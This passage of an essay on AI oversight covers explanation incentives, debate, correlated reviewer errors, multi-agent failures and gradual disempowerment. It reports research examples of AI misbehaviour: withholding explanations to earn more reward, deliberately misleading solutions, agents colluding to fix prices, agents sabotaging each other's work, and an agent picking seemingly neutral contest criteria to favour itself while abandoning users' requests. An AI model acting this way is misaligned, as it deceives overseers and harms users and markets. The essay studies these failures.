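Both sides are right about their own examples, which differ in whether the maker has to supply evidence. A programmer whose program stops usually knows why, perhaps because a counter goes down by one on every pass. If the inspector may reject any program submitted without such a reason, checking becomes easy again, even though judging an arbitrary program is still impossible. The maker does the extra work, but making something already involves some checking. According to thezvi, OpenAI's reasoning records show that the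 model put much of its effort into verification.

This changes the accelerator dilemma but doesn't remove it, because overseers who insist on evidence they can check give up every good design that lacks it. How much they lose depends on how many such designs there are, which nobody knows. Insisting on evidence also works only for properties that somebody can state precisely, such as that a program stops. It is harder to state precisely what would make the accelerator a good use of the money, so Wentworth's side has the stronger argument on questions of that kind.

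### What an AI gains by explaining badly

When nobody can write the specification, an overseer might ask the AI to explain its design. One could train the AI to do this by rewarding it both for the overseer's opinion of its action and for how informative its explanation is. But Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the AI may get more reward by withholding a good explanation if that explanation would make the overseer think less of the action.

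In an invented example, an AI's accelerator design looks excellent and earns 9 points. An honest explanation would reveal a weakness and lower the design's score to 3, but would earn 4 points of its own if it were fully informative. The AI then gets 7 points in total for explaining the design and 9 for saying nothing useful, so training pushes it away from explaining. It might also learn to prefer designs that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good.

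Saunders proposes that the overseer score the action before reading the explanation, using everything that earlier explanations revealed. Explanations earn points only for new information. The AI now gets 13 points for explaining the weakness (9 for the design and 4 for the explanation) and 9 for hiding it, so it explains. If it later proposes a similar design, the overseer already knows about the weakness and gives the design 3 points and the explanation none, so the AI stops proposing such designs.

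The scheme rewards the AI once for each kind of bad design it reveals, so it belongs in training, where nobody builds the accelerator. Saunders lists further difficulties. The overseer must be able to apply what it learns from one explanation to other designs. Rewarding each kind of explanation only once gives the AI little to learn from. And an AI may be able to produce a deceptive design some time before it can explain it, and nobody could detect the problem in the meantime.

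Christiano and colleagues studied what happens when people simply train an AI to answer questions about what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by planning actions too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the camera will show, so it must in some sense represent whether the diamond is still there or somebody has interfered with the camera. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", but they can train it only on simple cases where they know the answer.

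A reporter could do well on these cases either by translating what the AI knows into words or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the training gives no reason to prefer the honest reporter, which translates. Their answers differ when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, which is the case the owner built the reporter for. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of improved training methods and described a way each could fail. These counterexamples are imagined worst cases and don't show that a real AI would learn the wrong kind of reporter. They do mean that correct answers to questions people can check are only weak evidence that the reporter will answer other questions correctly.

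### Training an AI to satisfy a weaker checker

An AI can also learn to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. The prover earned rewards in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in others for wrong solutions that did, which gave the verifier practice at spotting errors.

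People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, so legibility to the small model had carried over to people, who took no part in the training. However, they became worse at judging the deliberately misleading solutions as the prover that wrote them improved. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check, but they were correct more often than the legible ones.

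The verifier learned from problems with known answers, and a new accelerator design has no known answer to check against. The hope is that an AI trained on checkable work will keep writing clearly when nobody can check the result, the same hope that Christiano and colleagues couldn't justify for the reporter. Still, an AI that has learned to set out its steps for a weaker reader gives a human overseer more usable information than one that never had to.

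### Debate and the error nobody can find

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each trying to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose a case for the accelerator consists of 1,024 steps, one of them wrong. The critic identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

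Debate can make up for knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages, and software verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Their position resembles that of an overseer whose AI systems have read the design record. It is less like that of an overseer whose designer has a secret, because no debater can quote a fact that only the designer knows.

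The ten-round method works only if the critic knows where the error is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which the critic can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and argues that it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. A quick test can show the critic that the number isn't prime without revealing any divisor. The critic knows that one of the two claims is false but not which one. The critic has to guess at every round and will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no divisor, so the judge will side with the wrong debater.

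Here the critic could show the judge the quick test instead, but most real disputes have no such shortcut. The judge also can't reject every argument with too many steps to search, because many correct arguments are that long too. This can go wrong even if nobody is hiding anything. Both debaters may be unaware of where the error is, so making the critic as able as the designer doesn't solve the problem.

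Researchers have since found partial remedies. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have the critic estimate how likely each step is to be true, without having to name the false one. Their guarantee requires that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. That holds for some arguments, but not for the argument that a design works when a fault in any one of its million parts would make it fail. Formal proof avoids the problem altogether because the checker goes through all 1,024 steps, but a formal proof requires a specification.

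### Reviewers who miss the same things

An overseer with several AI reviewers hopes that one will catch what another misses. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of the errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but the figure stays at 20% if they miss the same errors.

Real AI reviewers are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share mistaken beliefs, and sharing a developer or a set of instructions makes shared errors more likely. Switching to a different model can also make the review worse if the new model is weaker, as happened when Codex reviewed Claude's programs.

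Shared blind spots also make estimates of how many errors are left too low. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in an AI-built system, another finds 24, and 18 are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all errors, there are 40 in total (24 ÷ 0.6). The two have found 36 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that every error can be found, so if neither reviewer can see a certain kind of error, the estimate leaves out all errors of that kind and falsely reassures the overseer.

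Who wrote a check matters less when the check is simple. *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) reports new results in theoretical computer science for which Claude proposed the main ideas and wrote the programs that checked them. The human author took responsibility for verifying everything. If a checking program only has to confirm some arithmetic, a person can read it in a few minutes, so it hardly matters who wrote it. It matters much more who does the review when the reviewer has to judge whether a billing system treats members fairly. A proof checker is the extreme case of a simple check. It applies the same small set of rules to every proof, so an AI's blind spots can affect which theorem it chose to prove but not whether the proof is valid.

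### Building it again

Some checks don't require the overseer to trust any reviewer's judgement. Inspectors usually read a program's source code, but the computer runs a file that another program, the compiler, produced from it. Reading the source doesn't help if the file came from something else. To guard against this, several groups can each compile the source on their own machines and compare the results. If the files are identical, whatever the running program does comes from the source or from tools that all the groups share. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, makes much of its software reproducible in this way.

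No matter how capable the maker is, this removes one place where they could know something that a careful reader can't. It doesn't help anyone understand the source better. Mathematicians had no equivalent for the fluid-flow proof. They could rerun the Lean code but had no mechanical way to confirm that it matched the paper.

An overseer can go further and have someone else build a second system from the same request. Suppose another AI builds a billing system for the gyms without seeing the original, and the overseer runs both on the same million invented payments. Wherever the results differ, the request had left a decision open. If the original retries a failed payment three times and the new one retries it five times, the overseer has found a choice they didn't know anyone had made, and can ask the reason for it. The comparison recovers part of what the designer knew, including some options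 the designer didn't take, even if the designer kept no records.

The comparison can't reveal choices that both builders made in the same way. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two AI systems with similar training would probably share even more errors. The comparison also covers only the payments that the overseer thought to run. If the original system treats members born on 29 February differently, the comparison will miss this unless one of the invented members has that birthday.

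## Infrastructure and institutions made by many designers

One person or AI agent can design a whole billing system, though an agent may later forget its reasons. A stock market or a legal system has thousands of designers, none of whom designed the whole. If rival firms' AI systems build most of the world's infrastructure, each system may understand its own part well while no human or AI knows what the parts will do together.

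### Order that nobody planned

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), described institutions as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Whoever first claimed a field and promised it to their heirs did not know they were laying the foundation of civil law. People later credit a founder with the whole plan because they like to think every work has an author. Ferguson thought that Romulus and Lycurgus, the celebrated founders of Rome and Sparta, probably got credit for practices already in use.

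Delegates in Philadelphia wrote a constitution by agreement in 1787, so Ferguson went too far in adding that no constitution is ever formed that way. But the delegates didn't plan the political parties that soon ran the government under it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Ferguson's phrase and argued that an unplanned order can use more knowledge than any planner has. In his best-known example, from 1945, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Manufacturers everywhere use less tin without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The outcome is sensible, though no one designed it and hardly anyone understands it.

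A world built by many designers is therefore not automatically dangerous, but it does change who knows what. Suppose one firm's AI sets a city's electricity prices and lowers them at 2 a.m., when few people are using power. Another firm's AI charges delivery vans whenever power is cheapest. At 2 a.m. every van starts charging and the substation fails. The pricing AI knew that cheap power would attract customers, and the charging AI knew when its vans would charge, but neither designed the overload. Each would have had to forecast it, so neither had a head start over human overseers in predicting it.

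An inspector who read the two designs side by side could easily predict the overload. An overseer who can see several firms' systems may know more about their joint effects than any of the designers.

### More pairs than parts

The inspector's job is difficult because there are so many combinations of systems. Each of n systems can affect any other, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A designer's own system belongs to n − 1 of them, or 2/n of the total.

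| Systems | Pairs | Groups of three | Share of pairs that include a given system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 10% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 1% |

With 200 systems, a designer who understood every interaction that involved its own system would still have no inside knowledge of the other 99%.

These counts are upper limits, because most pairs hardly affect each other in a nearly decomposable world. But while a designer can enforce boundaries between the modules of one program, nobody does so between rival firms' systems. The charging system and the pricing system affected each other through the price of electricity, which neither firm had thought of as an interface.

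### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

Traders were already nervous that day about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Several other automated strategies then interacted with this program.

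| Trader or program | Purpose | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Sell at 9% of recent volume | Sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | Buy and resell quickly, never holding more than a few thousand contracts | Passed contracts back and forth, which raised volume |
| Traders who exploit price differences between markets | Buy where it is cheap and sell where it is dear | Bought E-Minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market |
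| Automatic pauses at individual firms | Stop trading after a sharp price move so that people can assess it | Removed many buyers at the same time |
| Placeholder offers | Meet a duty to quote a price at all times | Became the only offers left for some shares |

Each of these did roughly what its owner wanted. The damage came from a loop between the first two. In a simplified version, suppose other traders make 10,000 trades a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the next minute, counting the first sale. The program's sales then settle at 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09m) contracts a minute. That is about 990 if each contract changes hands once, about 1,640 if it changes hands five times, and 9,000 if it changes hands ten times. Above about eleven times, sales keep growing until something interrupts them. Whoever wrote the 9% rule could not work out m from it, because m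 depends on other firms' programs.

High-frequency traders did pass contracts around like this. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. The price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds at about the same time. No program had the job of checking whether there were enough long-term buyers for everything on sale. From 2:32 to 2:45, long-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Some shares later traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled the trades furthest from earlier prices.

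The crash was partly due to how the fund chose to sell. For an earlier sale of the same kind, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program had no price limit, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. An inspector could have criticised the missing limit without knowing anything about the other programs.

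A designed safeguard also stopped the fall in the E-Mini. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading across that whole market for five seconds, which gave everyone time to return, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause's designers didn't need to foresee the loop. But similar pauses made things worse for shares, because dozens of firms each applied their own. Many buyers disappeared together, leaving the remaining sellers with nobody to sell to.

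The crash did little to widen the foresight gap, because no program foresaw it. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, even though they had trading records and interviews.

### AI agents in a shared market

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for what AI agents might do to each other. The comparison is imperfect because the selling program in that crash followed a fixed rule, while a capable AI agent might notice that prices were collapsing and stop.

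Recent experiments give this hope limited support. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. Each program made sense if no other agent wrote one, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

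Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. Normally, sellers in this game keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

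The flooded queue and the fixed prices are both joint effects, but an overseer would need different information to deal with each. No agent wanted the queue to flood, so asking the agents beforehand might have revealed nothing. The agents in the private channel wanted high prices and knew why prices were high. Their agreement to keep prices high is an authored consequence with several authors, and a regulator who sees only the prices has to infer it. Inferring it is easy in an experiment where everyone's costs are known, but much harder in a real market.

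Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 situations of this sort in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* and also found that sellers could drift into charging high prices without an explicit communication channel. Telling agents to behave fairly often failed to prevent collusion when the rules still rewarded it. In other tests, groups of agents followed a majority or a designated authority even when an expert or a written standard contradicted it. Adding AI reviewers may therefore help less than it appears to if they discuss their conclusions before voting.

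In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, permanent storage and a chat server, then let researchers spend two weeks trying to provoke failures. Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, using computing resources the whole time. The researchers looked for single examples, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

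*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the stronger hypothesis that even perfectly aligned individual agents can't prevent failures when feedback and collective incentives dominate. The flash crash fits this well, since programs that followed their instructions produced it. Better agents can still make a difference, though. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same program to translate, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of older models locked each other out of the computer and wrote scripts to kill each other's work, and most of these runs ended by force or not at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although some of those agents had used force before the truce.

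### Whether a common author would see the whole

Competing firms can use the same AI model. If a few models design most systems, two copies of one model may design the van charger and set the electricity prices. Each copy could then infer the other's choices from what it would have done in the same position. One laboratory's model could have more information about a city than any firm there has.

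Copies do behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a game project, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. An agent that knew this about itself could predict what the other 17 would choose. But this similarity only helps an agent that uses it. The agents that flooded the job queue did so even though they could have reasoned that any trick that occurred to one of them would occur to all.

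Another of Anthropic's experiments found that, for most of the models tested, copies of the same model often failed to combine what each of them knew. Four copies had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each copy also knew facts the others didn't, and these together favoured the better one. The copies could talk before voting. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time.

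A common author would therefore probably also need shared records, which would have mixed effects on oversight. Firms that pooled their designs could foresee the overloaded substation, and so could a regulator who read the same records. But a shared channel also let Anthropic's sellers fix prices quickly. If only the AI systems could read the records, the firms would have fewer surprises, but the foresight gap would widen because the systems would foresee effects that nobody did before.

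Researchers could test this with a simulated town that runs on ten systems, such as power prices, van charging and traffic lights. Ten copies of one model would design the systems in half of the trials, and ten different models would design them in the other half. Within each half, the designers would share their records in only some of the trials. Before running the simulation, researchers would ask every designer, a team of people and a separate AI to predict what would go wrong. The team and the separate AI would each have all ten finished systems and any records that existed.

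If copies of one model with separate records predicted joint failures better than equally able but different models did, the shared weights would be giving them an advantage. If the advantage came only from shared records, people could have it too, provided they had time to read them. Real incident reports would also help. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that organisations using agents should have a right to the records relevant to a failure. With enough of these records, investigators could count how many failures came from one system and how many from several, and check whether any designer had predicted them.

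### What a plan leaves out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott collected cases against the idea that a single planner with complete records could prevent such surprises. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce, all the same age. A forester could then estimate the timber from a table, and an official in the capital could check the estimate. The first generation of trees did very well, but yields in the second fell by 20% to 30%, according to one estimate Scott cites. When the foresters cleared away undergrowth and dead wood, they also removed much of the life that kept the soil fertile.

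The planted forest was easier for the foresters to understand than the old one, but they still failed to foresee how it would behave. They understood every feature they had chosen, but the problems came from features they had removed without knowing that they mattered. Trees grow slowly, so the mistake stayed hidden for decades. The plan also didn't help the peasants who had gathered food and firewood in the old forest, which the timber tables left out.

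Scott makes a similar point about workplaces. Paris taxi drivers sometimes protest by obeying every traffic regulation exactly, which stops traffic in the city centre. The written rules work on ordinary days because drivers know when to bend them. Someone who knew only the regulations would badly misunderstand how Paris traffic works.

Scott chose cases where planning failed, so they don't show how often it fails. An AI planner might also leave out less than a forester with a table. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that the UK government used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. No minister could have read them all. But experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have relied mostly on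 samples or summaries. A warning that only one person sent and that fits no theme could disappear, much as the undergrowth did.

### Laws that AI helps to write

AI's role in lawmaking is growing, but nearly all of the public examples are drafts, reviews or trials. Kazakhstan has gone further than most. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* reports that the country's parliament used its own AI platform, with a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, to help draft a children's online safety bill with over 120 amendments. The platform is still in pilot testing, and deputies, lawyers and security experts reviewed and revised its proposals. Qazinform reports that the bill has gone to the government for review, so it is not yet law and people could still change any part of it.

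In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan for a new office that would use AI to regularly suggest changes to the law and issue legislation up to 70% faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. A later government white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of speed and calls for human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These statements of intention don't show that AI has taken over the drafting of Emirati law.

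Congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, then send the drafts to lawyers at the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an anonymous person who has advised the office says that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing a bill from scratch. This is one person's judgement and isn't based on measured hours. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the errors. Inexperience is another problem for the office, which employs 59% more lawyers than it did three Congresses ago, but with 22% less experience on average.

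The errors suggest that nobody knows why the draft says what it does, not that an AI knows secrets about the law it has written. A House lawyer who finds an odd definition in a bill would normally ask the person who drafted it. If that person pasted the text from a chatbot, they may know no more than the lawyer.

Some uses of AI may make the reasons for a design look better recorded than they are. Stokel-Walker reports that New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI that writes the first version of the notes explaining each clause of a bill. These notes are part of a law's design record. If an AI writes them after reading the finished clause, they contain its guess at the clause's purpose, which a later reader could mistake for the drafter's account.

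The same risk arises when AI removes rules. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a July 2025 order by Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, that state agencies use one company's AI to look for regulations they could simplify, with the aim of cutting regulation by a third. A rule whose purpose nobody wrote down is like the waterworks' second pump. An AI that reads only the rulebook can't tell whether the rule is a useless duplicate or a protection against something that happened decades ago.

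AI can also find what legislators missed. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that spotted a flaw in gambling legislation. The flaw let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to use AI to check its bills. The tool had no part in writing the law, so its advantage came purely from competence, and an ordinary citizen was able to use it. Law is unusually well suited to this sort of check because the text is public and anyone can have an AI read it.

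An AI that designs a rule may know whom the rule will favour. In several of Anthropic's translation experiments, the Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest over which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for criteria that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself not to be seen picking a metric to suit itself. The others accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. A user who saw only the contest rules might have thought them fair.

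### Institutions that no longer need people

Rules are only part of an institution. In Christiano's story, machines regulate other machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose influence over institutions without any AI plotting to take it.

Their argument begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people at all. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions need people to do the work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, funded mostly by wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

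If AI does most of the work, this second reason weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The winners can spend their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to use either to protect their position. People might even get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

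Citizens could lose influence over a government and still foresee what it will do. But losing influence and losing foresight are connected, because people who do an institution's work also learn how it behaves. When clerks run a benefits office, some of them know which applicants the rules fail, just as Scott's taxi drivers know which regulations to ignore. If AI replaces the clerks, that knowledge either disappears or moves to the AI. Kulveit and colleagues rely on Christiano's 2019 essay on whether people could oversee all this AI labour, so their paper isn't independent evidence that oversight will fail.

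Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, objected in an online discussion that accounts of this kind are vague and speculative, with neither clear steps from today's world to the bad one nor a model of which factors are critical. He can imagine many futures that go better because AI handles complexity and coordination better than people do. In his view, inequality might rise without humanity as a whole losing control. If somebody gave an AI a foolish instruction, other AI systems could forecast the consequences, and people would see the problem early.

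One participant replied that it takes only a few people to ignore the forecasts, or to welcome what they predict. Gooen answered that sensible people usually stop small groups from doing catastrophic damage, as they do with cyberattacks. Another participant thought that people had already lost control to corporations and impersonal procedures. Gooen asked for a measure showing this decline, and the participant admitted having looked for decades without finding a satisfactory one.

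Gooen is right about the missing steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes plausible pressures but doesn't estimate how strong they are, and a pressure can exist for a long time without determining the outcome. For example, voters who outnumber company owners could tax AI profits and keep the right to vote. But Gooen's optimism assumes that people can generally control AI systems and that these systems have no serious gaps in judgement. Kulveit and colleagues say that controlling each system isn't enough. The flash crash is a small example that supports their view, and the five-second pause is an equally small one that supports Gooen's, though an exchange can suspend trading far more easily than a country can suspend its economy.

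Even if Gooen is right that AI would manage complexity well and there would be fewer nasty surprises, the foresight gap could still widen, because AI systems would foresee more of what institutions do and people might not keep up. His remedy works only if the forecasts reach people and people have reason to trust them. Kazakhstan plans to use its platform to model the effects of proposed laws and later to monitor how those laws work in practice. If its parliament published both the forecasts and the monitoring results, anyone could check how often the forecasts came true, which is close to the kind of benchmark Gooen asked for.
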